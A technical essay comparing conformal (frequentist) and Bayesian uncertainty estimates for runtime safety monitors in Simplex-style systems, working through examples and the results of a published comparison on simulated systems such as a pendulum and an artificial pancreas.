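# Frequentist or Bayesian uncertainty for safety monitors: when the extra cost of Bayesian inference is justified

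## What a safety monitor decides, and two ways to measure its uncertainty

A safety monitor runs alongside a system and warns, or triggers a safe fallback, when it predicts harm. Fighter aircraft carry one that prevents crashes into the ground, and engineers build others for cars, robots and medical devices. Medical screening software uses the same idea when it passes doubtful scans to a doctor, as do guardrails that hold back risky actions by AI agents.

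A safety monitor's predictions of danger are sometimes wrong, so the monitor also needs a measure of how far to trust each one. Frequentist methods get this measure by checking how often the predictor errs on labelled data kept out of its training. Bayesian methods get it by keeping a probability distribution over the models, or the hidden states of the system, that could explain the data. Bayesian methods usually take more computation and tuning, and whether the result justifies the extra effort is an open question in each application.

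### The Simplex architecture

A self-driving car might use a neural network that drives well on most days, but nobody can prove that the network will always avoid an obstacle. The car also has a much simpler controller that can only brake to a stop, and engineers have thoroughly verified that it does this correctly. A monitor tracks the car's speed and surroundings and switches to the simpler controller when it predicts a collision.

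Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. It remains the usual starting point for learned controllers. For example, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on it and stresses that the fallback does not have to match what the advanced controller can do.

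The monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s² needs v²/2a = 25 metres to stop. If it is 24 metres from a wall, it has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the states that break no safety rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the fallback can still keep the system safe from there. It describes a common method of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin and switching to the fallback as soon as the system leaves the shrunken set.

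(The fallback need not always carry a proof of its own. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace verification in advance. The monitor then carries more of the weight.)

For a simple machine, engineers can work out the recoverable states from its equations. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this for a real inverted pendulum under neural control in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. For a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they instead used a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on quantities such as speed or distance to obstacles. Neither monitor estimated its own uncertainty.

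That estimate is necessary in harder cases for two reasons. First, real machines deviate from their equations, and as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a large enough deviation voids any guarantee derived from those equations. Second, the exact calculation can be too slow, because a monitor must repeatedly check, within strict time limits, whether the system can reach an unsafe state within a set time. *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) addresses this second problem with a neural network trained on examples labelled by a slow, exact checker. The network is fast but occasionally wrong.

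### Wrong predictions and rejected ones

A monitor can raise a false alarm, where it predicts danger but there is none, or give a false negative, where it predicts safety but harm follows.

Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on the application. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a monitor of the Simplex kind whose "advanced controller" is the human pilot, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A false negative would have killed him. Yet Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had told researchers that a single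 false fly-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. For elevator doors, a false negative is worse, because failing to detect a person is more serious than reopening for no reason.

With a measure of uncertainty, the monitor can also reject a prediction, which means declining to rely on it and handing the case to the fallback, a slower check or a person. A wrong prediction that the monitor fails to reject is called a missed error.

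| Prediction | Truth | If the monitor accepts it | If the monitor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The system carries on | A needless handover |
| Safe | Danger (false negative) | Missed error: harm | The fallback, check or person can prevent harm |
| Danger | Safe (false alarm) | Missed error: a needless intervention | A slower check or a person can clear it |
| Danger | Danger | The fallback acts | The fallback acts, perhaps after a delay |

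A missed error is any wrong prediction that the monitor accepts, whether a false negative or a false alarm. A false negative that the monitor rejects is therefore not a missed error, and it may do no harm. An accepted false alarm is a missed error, but it usually does little harm. In the car example, the car brakes whenever the monitor predicts "danger" or rejects a prediction, so rejection helps only when it catches a wrong "safe" prediction. Bortolussi and colleagues let the designer choose which kind of error the rejection rule should catch, and they regard false negatives as the critical kind in safety applications.

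Two rates describe how well rejection works. The detection rate is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, and the rejection rate is the share of all predictions that it rejects. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong, and rejects 400, including 45 of the wrong ones. Its detection rate is 90%, its rejection rate is 4%, and it misses five errors. The detection rate means little without the rejection rate, because a monitor that rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

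### What a frequentist statement claims

A frequentist statement describes how often a method errs over repeated use. For monitors, the main tool is conformal prediction, which turns any predictor's scores into sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. It estimates how large the predictor's errors are from a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training. For the car, the possible sets are "safe", "danger", both, or neither, and the monitor can act only on a set with exactly one answer.

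Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. If the designer picks an error level δ, the guarantee reads

Probability(the set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee holds for finite amounts of data, whatever the predictor and however the data are distributed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that, with K calibration examples and scores that vary continuously, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(K + 1). With 999 examples and a 95% target, coverage is therefore between 95% and 95.1%.

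High coverage alone doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that always answered "safe or danger" would have perfect coverage and no content.

The standard guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. Data from a moving car fit this assumption poorly, because one foggy second tends to follow another. The effect on coverage may still be small in practice. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) reports that measured coverage stayed consistent with the target on time-ordered data, although the theorem no longer applied. That result covers only the paper's simulated systems, so coverage would have to be measured again on a new system.

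The more serious limitation is that the guarantee is an average. Say the car meets clear weather 90% of the time and fog 10% of the time, and that its sets contain the truth in 99% of clear cases but only 60% of foggy ones. Then overall coverage is

0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 60% = 89.1% + 6% = 95.1%.

The monitor meets a 95% coverage target, since its prediction sets leave out the true answer in only 490 of 10,000 cases. But 400 of those misses fall in the 1,000 foggy cases, so the monitor fails two times in five in fog, even though its overall 95% guarantee is correct. That guarantee also holds only for this mix of weather. In a valley where it is foggy half the time, coverage drops to 79.5%.

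*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a predictor can achieve its coverage on average and still fail systematically in one part of the population. It adds that the guarantee averages over the batches of data one might have drawn, so an unlucky batch can produce a predictor that fails on nearly all later cases.

The natural fix is to calibrate separately for fog, which works if the car can recognise fog and somebody has collected enough foggy examples. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, reports that a single calibration for everyone undercovered the groups whose prediction errors had unusually heavy tails, while separate calibration undercovered the groups with few calibration patients. Even with finer splits, an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the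 distribution of the data, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

### What a Bayesian statement claims

Bayesian inference starts by making such assumptions. A Bayesian statement concerns belief: how probable something is, given a prior (what one assumed beforehand), a model of how the data arise, and the data themselves. Bayes' rule combines them. For unknown quantities w, such as the weights of a neural network, and data D,

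p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over w given the data. In the car, the advantage of a Bayesian monitor is that it can estimate the probability of a collision on this approach, in this fog, which the frequentist average does not provide. However, the estimate is only as good as the prior and the model.

The posterior also helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world or the sensors, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. For example, the posterior might contain many versions of the car's collision predictor. If every version predicts a 50% chance of collision, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a better sensor might help. If half of them predict 0% and the other half 100%, the average is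 still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic, and labelled examples from similar fog would show which half is right. A single ordinary network that outputs 50% cannot distinguish these cases.

A posterior can be confidently wrong, though, and it can get there by two routes that behave differently as data come in.

The first is a bad prior. Suppose engineers are estimating how often the car's predictor errs in fog, but they base their prior on clear-weather driving and give it the weight of 1,000 earlier cases with 2 errors. In a model this simple, Bayesian updating adds the new counts to the old ones. The predictor then errs in 5 of 50 foggy cases, a rate of 10%. The posterior, with 7 errors in 1,050 cases, centres on 0.7%, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.2%. If the true rate is near 10%, the whole interval is far too low. More data does help here. After 5,000 foggy cases with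 500 errors, the posterior centres on 8.4%.

The second route is a wrong model, and more data makes the problem worse. Suppose the car is 24 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The model accounts for the range sensor's random noise of about 1 metre per reading, but not for fog, which adds 2 metres to every reading. A burst of 100 readings averages 26 metres. With no strong prior, the posterior for the distance has a 95% interval from 25.8 to 26.2 metres, and the calculated probability that the car can stop in time is practically 1, even though it can't. Another thousand readings would only narrow the interval around the wrong distance.

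*Position* (Melev and Kauermann, 2025), which argues that there is no free Bayesian uncertainty quantification, uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to explain when Bayesian and frequentist methods agree. For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, and under weak conditions, the prior matters less as data accumulate, and Bayesian intervals end up with valid frequentist coverage. But modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so the prior keeps its influence, and there is little guidance on how to choose one for millions of weights.

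They propose testing Bayesian intervals the frequentist way, by building them from many datasets and checking whether they contain the true value as often as their stated probability. That seems right for a safety monitor, whether or not one accepts their further claim that the posterior doesn't measure uncertainty at all. Testing on held-out foggy drives would immediately reveal the 2-metre error, but testing on held-out clear-weather drives would miss it, and relying on those drives would make a conformal monitor just as unreliable.

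### The yardstick: expected cost

Since the two routes claim different things, comparing them needs a measure that is neutral between them. What matters to the people in the car is what happens once the monitor has made its decisions:

**Expected cost = missed errors × cost of a miss + rejections × cost of a rejection + computing, delay and tuning.**

Bayesian inference is justified when it lowers the first two terms by more than it raises the third. When a monitor produces both false negatives and false alarms, the loss per error is an average over the two, and it is better to count them separately if one kind is much more harmful.

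In an invented example, a frequentist monitor misses 10 errors and rejects 20,000 predictions out of a million, while a Bayesian one misses 4 errors and rejects 25,000. Each rejection costs 1 unit. If a miss costs 10,000 units, the first two terms come to 120,000 for the frequentist monitor and 65,000 for the Bayesian one, so the Bayesian monitor is worth up to 55,000 units of extra computing, delay and tuning. If a miss costs only 500 units, the totals are 25,000 and 27,000, and the Bayesian monitor is worse even before those extras are counted. The two monitors break even when a miss costs about 830 times as much as a rejection. The Bayesian monitor can therefore be worth using in an aircraft but not in a warehouse robot, even if the error rates are the same in both.

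Designers can also trade off the first two terms against each other. Bortolussi and colleagues include a setting in their frequentist rejection rule that raises the penalty for accepting a wrong prediction. A higher setting makes the monitor reject more predictions, while a lower one may let some errors through. Comparing methods at only one setting can make either look better than it is, so reports should give the rejection rate alongside every detection rate.

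The third term is easy to underrate. Bortolussi and colleagues warn that Bayesian neural networks may perform extremely poorly without careful choices, including the prior over the weights. Developers have to make those choices again for each new system. Delay can also be directly dangerous. Across all their monitors, frequentist and Bayesian, a prediction with its uncertainty check took between 2 milliseconds and 0.3 seconds. The F-16 of May 2016 was losing more than 900 feet every second. At that rate, an aircraft falls about 2 feet during a 2-millisecond check and about 270 feet during a 0.3-second check.

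## How the conformal and the Bayesian monitor work, step by step

Bortolussi and colleagues built a frequentist monitor and a Bayesian monitor. Both use a small neural network to predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a time limit, and both learn from labelled examples when to reject the network's prediction. The frequentist monitor measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, while the Bayesian one uses a probability distribution over the network's weights.

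One of the test systems is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller keeps upright by pushing a cart underneath it. Its state consists of the rod's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The system is unsafe if the rod leans more than 45 degrees, and the monitor has to predict whether that will happen within the next five units of time.

### Labels from a slow checker

To train the networks, Bortolussi and colleagues needed states with known answers. The pendulum's future follows entirely from its present state, so a simulator can run the equations forward and report whether the rod passes 45 degrees. A cruise controller in the same set of tests can behave in several ways from one state, and simulating one of them would prove nothing about the others. For systems like this they used dReal, a program that tries to prove mathematically that the system can or cannot reach an unsafe state.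 Where dReal could prove neither, they labelled the state unsafe. (A few of the "false negatives" in such a system may therefore be predictions that were right.)

Each system had 20,000 sampled states for training and calibration, or 100,000 for a helicopter model with 29 variables. About 70% were for training and the rest for calibration. Another 10,000 states were for testing. Some sets of states were sampled uniformly over the allowed range, while others had roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe states.

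The sampling method matters because coverage can drop when the mix of cases changes, as with the car in fog. A well-controlled pendulum spends most of its time nearly upright, which uniform sampling doesn't reflect. *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative that draws each state about as often as random simulated runs visit it.

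Each network has three hidden layers of ten neurons and outputs a probability for "unsafe". For the pendulum, each network has 261 weights, counting the constant added at each neuron.

### From a score to a p-value

The frequentist monitor starts with ordinary training, which settles on one value for each weight. Inductive conformal prediction comes next. In the original form of conformal prediction, engineers had to retrain the model for every new case. The inductive form avoids this by training once and keeping a calibration set aside. It has five steps:

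1. Define a score for any state x and label y: 1 − f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to that label. A low score means that the label agrees with the network's output.
2. Compute the score of every calibration example, using its true label.
3. For a new state, compute one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe".
4. Turn each of those two scores into a p-value, which is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high.
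5. Choose an error level δ and keep every label whose p-value is above δ. These labels form the prediction set.

The p-value counts the new case as one extra example. With K calibration scores, the formula is

p(y) = (number of calibration scores ≥ the score of y, plus 1) / (K + 1).

Suppose there are only nine calibration scores: 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70. The 0.70 comes from a wrong prediction, because the network gave the true label a probability of only 30%. The other eight predictions were right.

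Now the network gives a new state a 90% probability of "unsafe". The score for "unsafe" is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Three calibration scores are at least 0.1, so the p-value is (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. The score for "safe" is 0.9, which is higher than every calibration score, so its p-value is (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1.

At an error level of 20%, only "unsafe" stays in the set, so the monitor has a usable answer. At 5%, both labels stay in, because nine examples are too few to rule out either label. At 50%, the set is empty.

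The formula above counts ties in full. Bortolussi and colleagues instead multiply the number of ties, including the extra 1, by a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, the p-value for "unsafe" then falls between 0.3 and 0.4, and the one for "safe" between 0 and 0.1. The random factor makes coverage exactly 1 − δ, whereas the formula above guarantees coverage of at least 1 − δ.

### Confidence and credibility

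The monitor can describe each prediction by two numbers that cover all error levels, so it doesn't have to fix a level in advance. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, here 0.4. Confidence is 1 minus the p-value of the other label, here 0.9. The set contains exactly one label for every error level from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.4.

(The confidence of 0.9 has nothing to do with the network's own 90%. If the network gave "unsafe" 99.5%, confidence would still be 0.9, because no p-value can be lower than 1/10 with nine calibration examples.)

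Low confidence means that the other label is also plausible, while low credibility means that even the predicted label fits the calibration examples badly. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) connects these cases to two established reasons for rejecting a prediction. A prediction set with both labels leads to an ambiguity rejection, which is typical of states near the border between safe and unsafe. An empty set leads to a novelty rejection, which is meant for states unlike the training data.

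Coverage is easy to mistake for the accuracy of the predictions that the monitor accepts. A set with both labels always contains the truth, and an empty set never does. All the remaining errors must therefore fall on the sets with one label, which gives

error rate among accepted predictions = (δ − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

If the error level is 5%, no sets are empty and half of the sets contain one label, the error rate among accepted predictions is 0.05/0.5 = 10%, twice what the designer might expect. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018) describe the opposite extreme in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*. If the error level is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the other predictions must be right, because the empty sets already account for the expected errors. They add that this would be unusual in practice.

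Early papers on this kind of monitor treated the formula as exact. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that with a fixed calibration set it is only approximately right, and only when that set is large. A correct version needs a second parameter. The difference should be small with the thousands of calibration examples used here, but it would be too large to ignore with a calibration set of 50 medical scans.

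### The frequentist rejection rule

Bortolussi and colleagues then use the calibration set to learn how low confidence or credibility must be before the monitor rejects. They take out one example at a time, compute its confidence and credibility from the remaining scores, and record whether the network got it wrong. For the pendulum, this gives about 6,000 points, each marked "right" or "wrong", in a square with confidence on one axis and credibility on the other.

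They then fit a support vector classifier, which looks for a boundary, straight or curved, that leaves as wide a gap as possible between two groups of points. The monitor rejects any prediction that falls on the "wrong" side.

The difficulty is that errors are rare. If the network gets 30 of the 6,000 examples wrong, a rule that never rejects is right 99.5% of the time and is useless. So the classifier has to pay more for one kind of mistake than for the other. With q examples, n errors and a strictness setting r, the penalties are

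missed error: r × q / (2n)

needless rejection: q / (2r × (q − n)).

At r = 1, the penalty in this example is 100 for a missed error and about 0.5 for a needless rejection, a ratio of 199 to 1. That ratio depends only on how rare errors are, not on how much harm they do. A designer who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless rejection would need to raise r to about 7. The ratio grows with the square of r because r multiplies the penalty for a miss and divides the penalty for a needless rejection.

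The conformal guarantee covers prediction sets at a fixed error level. It doesn't extend to this rule, so the share of errors that the classifier's boundary will catch isn't guaranteed. Bortolussi and colleagues show how to add a second conformal layer, with "accept" and "reject" as the labels. This layer needs fresh calibration examples, and it is calibrated separately for errors and correct predictions because it would otherwise fail mostly on the rare errors. In the version they call "risky", the monitor rejects only when "reject" is the only label in the set. This is meant to lower the rejection rate, but the designer has to tune the error level for each system to avoid letting more errors through.

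### A distribution over networks

The Bayesian monitor uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The architecture is the same as before. The prior for every weight is a standard normal distribution, so before training, each weight has a 95% chance of lying between about −2 and 2.

The data enter through the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the true labels in the training set. This is the product of the probabilities for the individual examples, so small differences compound over 14,000 examples. If one set of weights gives every true label 99% and another gives every true label 98%, the likelihood of the first is more than 10^61 times that of the second. The posterior therefore occupies a tiny part of the space that the prior covers, and most of the computation goes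 into finding that part.

In Bayes' rule, the numerator p(D | w) × p(w) is easy to calculate for any particular w. The denominator is an integral over all possible weights,

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw,

and since the network is a nonlinear function of its weights, this integral has no closed formula. Brute force doesn't help either. Trying just ten values for each of the 261 weights would take 10^261 evaluations.

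A prediction requires another integral of the same kind, which averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(unsafe | x, D) = ∫ p(unsafe | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

If we could draw weights from the posterior, an average over the draws would approximate this integral. Bortolussi and colleagues tried two ways of getting such draws, variational inference (VI) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).

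### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. A common choice is a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each weight. Training adjusts these means and variances, much as ordinary training adjusts the weights.

"Closest" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q is from another. It is the average, over weights drawn from q, of log q(w) − log p(w | D). Nobody can compute this directly, because the posterior contains the unknown p(D). But substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

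log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior),

where KL is the divergence and the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is

ELBO = (average of log p(D | w) for w drawn from q) − KL(q ‖ prior).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Every term in the ELBO can be calculated or estimated by sampling.

Its average log-likelihood term is higher when q concentrates on weights that fit the data well, but its other term, the divergence from the prior, penalises that concentration. For example, if a single weight has a standard normal prior and q has mean 2, the penalty is about 2.3 when q has a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 3.8 when the standard deviation is 0.1. Narrowing q from 0.5 to 0.1 is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than about 1.5.

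The approximation error comes from the choice of family. If two different sets of weights explain the data about equally well, a single normal distribution can't have a peak at each, and it will usually settle around one of them. Its draws then agree more than draws from the true posterior would. This makes the monitor too ready to judge that things are safe, because it treats agreement between draws as a sign of safety. More training doesn't fix this, although a richer family might.

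### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It treats the weights as a position in a landscape whose height is −log[p(D | w) p(w)], so that likely weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm then simulates a ball rolling over this landscape:

1. Start from the current weights and give the ball a push of random strength and direction.
2. Calculate its path in many small steps, using the slope of the landscape.
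3. Compare the total energy at the end with the total energy at the start. A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so any difference is a numerical error.
4. If energy has not risen, accept the new position. If it has risen by an amount E, accept with probability e^(−E), and otherwise stay put. A rise of 0.1 means acceptance about 90% of the time.
5. Record the position and repeat.

The unknown p(D) does not affect the sampling, because it only shifts the log posterior by a constant. In the long run, the fraction of recorded positions in each region matches that region's posterior probability.

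Nobody can say in advance how long the chain must run before its samples are representative. If a high ridge separates two valleys, the ball may stay in one of them for the whole computation, and the samples will look as if the other valley did not exist. The step size and the number of steps also have to be chosen carefully. Steps that are too large are constantly refused, and steps that are too small barely move the ball. Bortolussi and colleagues call it far from trivial to control how well the chain explores.

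Both methods can leave out some of the networks that fit the data. VI can miss them because the family of distributions the designer picked may not cover them, and HMC can miss them because the computation has to stop before it has explored every possibility.

### From 100 networks to a rejection

To judge a new state, the Bayesian monitor draws 100 sets of weights, runs the 100 networks on the state and computes the mean and variance of their outputs. The mean is used as the probability that an ordinary network would output, and the variance measures how much the networks' outputs differ.

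A hundred draws are enough to estimate the mean roughly, but they can miss rare disagreement. Suppose networks making up 1% of the posterior give "unsafe" a probability near 100%, and the rest give it a probability near zero. If the draws are independent, the chance that none of the 100 networks comes from that 1% is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case the monitor would report near-perfect agreement, even though 1% of the posterior rates the state as almost certainly unsafe. Successive HMC samples are correlated, so 100 of them are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent draws.

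Bortolussi and colleagues wanted the rejection rule to be Bayesian as well, so they used a Gaussian process classifier. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar values. Here the inputs are pairs of mean and variance, and the classifier converts the function's value into a probability between 0 and 1 that the network's prediction is wrong. It learns from held-out states with known answers.

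This step again requires an integral that has no formula. The monitor approximates it with the Laplace method, which replaces a distribution that is hard to integrate with a normal distribution centred on its peak. This approximation is in addition to those in VI or HMC, and to the information lost when the monitor reduces 100 outputs to two numbers.

The monitor rejects a prediction when its estimated probability of being wrong exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold that maximises

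detection rate − share of correct predictions rejected.

This criterion also implicitly weights errors against needless rejections. With 30 errors among 6,000 examples, catching one more error raises the detection rate by 1/30, while one more needless rejection lowers the total by 1/5,970. Catching one error therefore counts as much as avoiding 199 needless rejections, the same ratio as in the frequentist rule at r = 1.

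The ratio depends on the network's accuracy. A network with 120 errors among 6,000 examples gets a ratio of only 49 to 1. At the default settings, the less accurate of two networks therefore gets the more lenient rejection rule, the opposite of what one would want in a safety monitor. Two monitors built on networks of different accuracy also use different ratios, even if their rules look equivalent.

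### What confidence and credibility add to the raw probability

A simpler monitor would skip these steps and reject an input whenever the network's top probability (the larger of its two outputs) is too low. Researchers have known this rule since C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s. According to *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012), with two classes it is best to reject whenever 1 minus the top probability exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a rejection, the monitor should reject any input whose top probability is below 99.9%.

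That rule assumes the probabilities are right, but neural networks are often overconfident. Bortolussi and colleagues say that raw probabilities detected errors poorly in their earlier experiments, which they take as support for more principled measures such as conformal prediction. But with two classes and the score 1 − f_y, conformal prediction can't improve on the raw probability's ranking.

To see why, call the top probability m. The predicted label has score 1 − m and the other label has score m. Write N(s) for the number of calibration scores that are at least s. Then, ignoring tie-breaking,

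credibility = (N(1 − m) + 1) / (K + 1)

confidence = 1 − (N(m) + 1) / (K + 1).

As m rises, 1 − m falls, so at least as many calibration scores reach it and credibility rises or stays the same. Meanwhile fewer scores reach m itself, or equally many, so confidence also rises or stays the same. The nine calibration scores from before give these values:

| Top probability | Difference between the two probabilities | Credibility | Confidence |
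|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 96% | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 99.5% | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The values in each column never decrease. Two predictions with the same top probability get the same credibility and the same confidence, however unusual one of the states is. Random tie-breaking can give them different values, but only by chance.

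This makes credibility a poor detector of novelty here, although Bortolussi and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely a state is to come from the same distribution as the training data. A very unfamiliar state still has high credibility if the network gives its predicted label a probability of 99.9%. A score based on distances to training examples can change this. Card and colleagues predict labels from a sum of training examples weighted by distance, and use the same distances to score how unusual a new case is.

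The result also simplifies an older version of the rejection rule. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (2019), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues trained four linear classifiers to find separate thresholds on confidence and credibility for false negatives and false positives. The monitor rejected a prediction if either measure fell below the stricter of its two thresholds. Each threshold amounts to a cut-off on the top probability, so the rule reduces to a single cut-off, the highest of the four. The curved boundary of 2021 is more flexible and could, for instance, reject a middle range of probabilities while accepting those on either side, but its decision still depends only on the top probability.

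The conformal monitor also treats predictions the same way whichever label the network predicted, so a 97% "safe" and a 97% "unsafe" get the same result, even if the designer trained the rule to catch only false negatives. Calibrating separately for each label would remove this limitation, because each label would then have its own set of scores. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes this variant and recommends it when one label is much rarer.

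Raw probabilities did badly in the earlier experiments, where Bortolussi and colleagues tested the difference between the two class probabilities, 2m − 1. This difference ranks predictions in the same order as m, and so in the same order as confidence and credibility. But they judged it by looking at a plot, without fitting a threshold. Right and wrong predictions overlapped too much in the plot for their purposes, especially for a model of a spiking neuron.

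They picked the conformal cut-off by eye too. Apart from random tie-breaking, it accepts a prediction only if the network gives it a higher probability than it gave to any wrong answer in calibration. With 6,000 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value without tie-breaking is 1/6,001, or about 0.000167, and their three error levels lay between 0.000167 and 0.000175. At these levels, a prediction passes only if every calibration score is below its top probability. Scores above 0.5 come from mistakes, and the highest one is the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer in its most confident mistake.

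This rule is sensible, and it rejected 43 of 44 errors across 30,000 test states while rejecting between 0.5% and 5% of all predictions. It is also just a threshold on the raw probability, so applying it doesn't require computing a p-value.

The p-values did help in one respect, by spreading out probabilities close to 100%. When a network is very accurate, nearly all its probabilities are in this range, and a plot or a smooth classifier may fail to separate 99% from 99.99%. A logarithmic scale would also spread them out, since the log-odds, ln(m / (1 − m)), are 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%. But tiny changes in the network's output can then change credibility a lot. Bortolussi and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data could give very different credibility to the same states, and that this made the monitor reject too much.

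The obvious test is to fit the same cost-weighted classifier to the log-odds alone, on the same network, and compare detection rates at equal rejection rates. Neither the 2019 papers nor the 2021 one reports this test. Until somebody runs it, the learned threshold is the most likely reason for the frequentist monitor's good error detection. If that monitor beats the Bayesian one on the six simulated systems, the reason has to be a better network, a better threshold, or errors in the Bayesian approximations, rather than better ranking by conformal prediction.

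The Bayesian variance, by contrast, can contain information that a single network's top probability does not. For example, two states can have the same mean probability of 75%, but the networks agree on one and split between 51% and 99% on the other. A rejection rule that uses the variance can treat these states differently. This should help most where training data are missing, because different draws from the posterior are likely to disagree there, whereas an ordinary network's output is close to arbitrary and may well be near 100%. In these experiments, however, the test states came from the same distribution as the training states, so few of them were in regions without training data.

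A monitor can also use the variance without relying on the posterior being right. Cairoli and colleagues point out that Bayesian uncertainty comes with no guarantee, since it depends on the prior and on approximate inference. For monitors that predict a quantity, such as how close the system will come to danger, they suggest applying conformal prediction to the Bayesian mean and scaling the errors by the Bayesian estimate of spread. If calibration shows that errors stay within twice the estimated spread as often as required, a state with a spread of 0.1 gets an interval of ±0.2 and a state with a spread of 0.5 gets ±1. The interval's width varies from state to state, but its coverage is still an average over all states, so their description of the guarantee as point-specific is too strong.

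## The direct comparison on six simulated systems

Bortolussi and colleagues ran the conformal monitor and two Bayesian monitors, one using VI and one using HMC, on six simulated systems. The conformal monitor did better on average, but on two of the systems the better choice depends on how serious a missed error is. Their conclusion that the frequentist approach outperforms the Bayesian ones "in all metrics and configurations" is therefore too strong. We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference comes from Bayesian inference.

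The inverted pendulum and a model of a nerve cell have two variables each, and the nerve cell's voltage must not drop below its resting range. A set of three water tanks has three variables and is unsafe if any water level leaves a fixed range. The cruise controller has four variables and is unsafe if the car falls at least 1 metre per second below its reference speed. An artificial pancreas has six variables and must keep blood glucose above 3.9 millimoles per litre. The helicopter has 29 variables and must not reach the ground.

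The monitors always receive the exact state, without sensor noise. The 10,000 test states for each system come from the same distribution as the training and calibration states. The states are therefore exchangeable by design, which suits conformal prediction.

### Results before retraining

Bortolussi and colleagues trained each monitor five times, on different random splits of the same labelled states, and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the network's predictions, the detection rate and the rejection rate, in percent.

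| System | Variables | Conformal | VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.55 / 100.00 / 5.37 | 99.72 / 83.81 / 1.46 | 99.03 / 96.70 / 9.68 |
| Nerve cell | 2 | 99.79 / 100.00 / 3.95 | 98.47 / 85.76 / 6.04 | 98.69 / 99.24 / 21.84 |
| Water tanks | 3 | 99.81 / 100.00 / 4.40 | 99.58 / 74.92 / 1.06 | 98.13 / 93.30 / 6.56 |
| Cruise controller | 4 | 99.88 / 100.00 / 3.63 | 99.25 / 91.15 / 3.67 | 98.16 / 98.04 / 7.75 |
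| Artificial pancreas | 6 | 99.64 / 100.00 / 4.97 | 99.30 / 97.17 / 5.36 | 98.35 / 96.73 / 9.34 |
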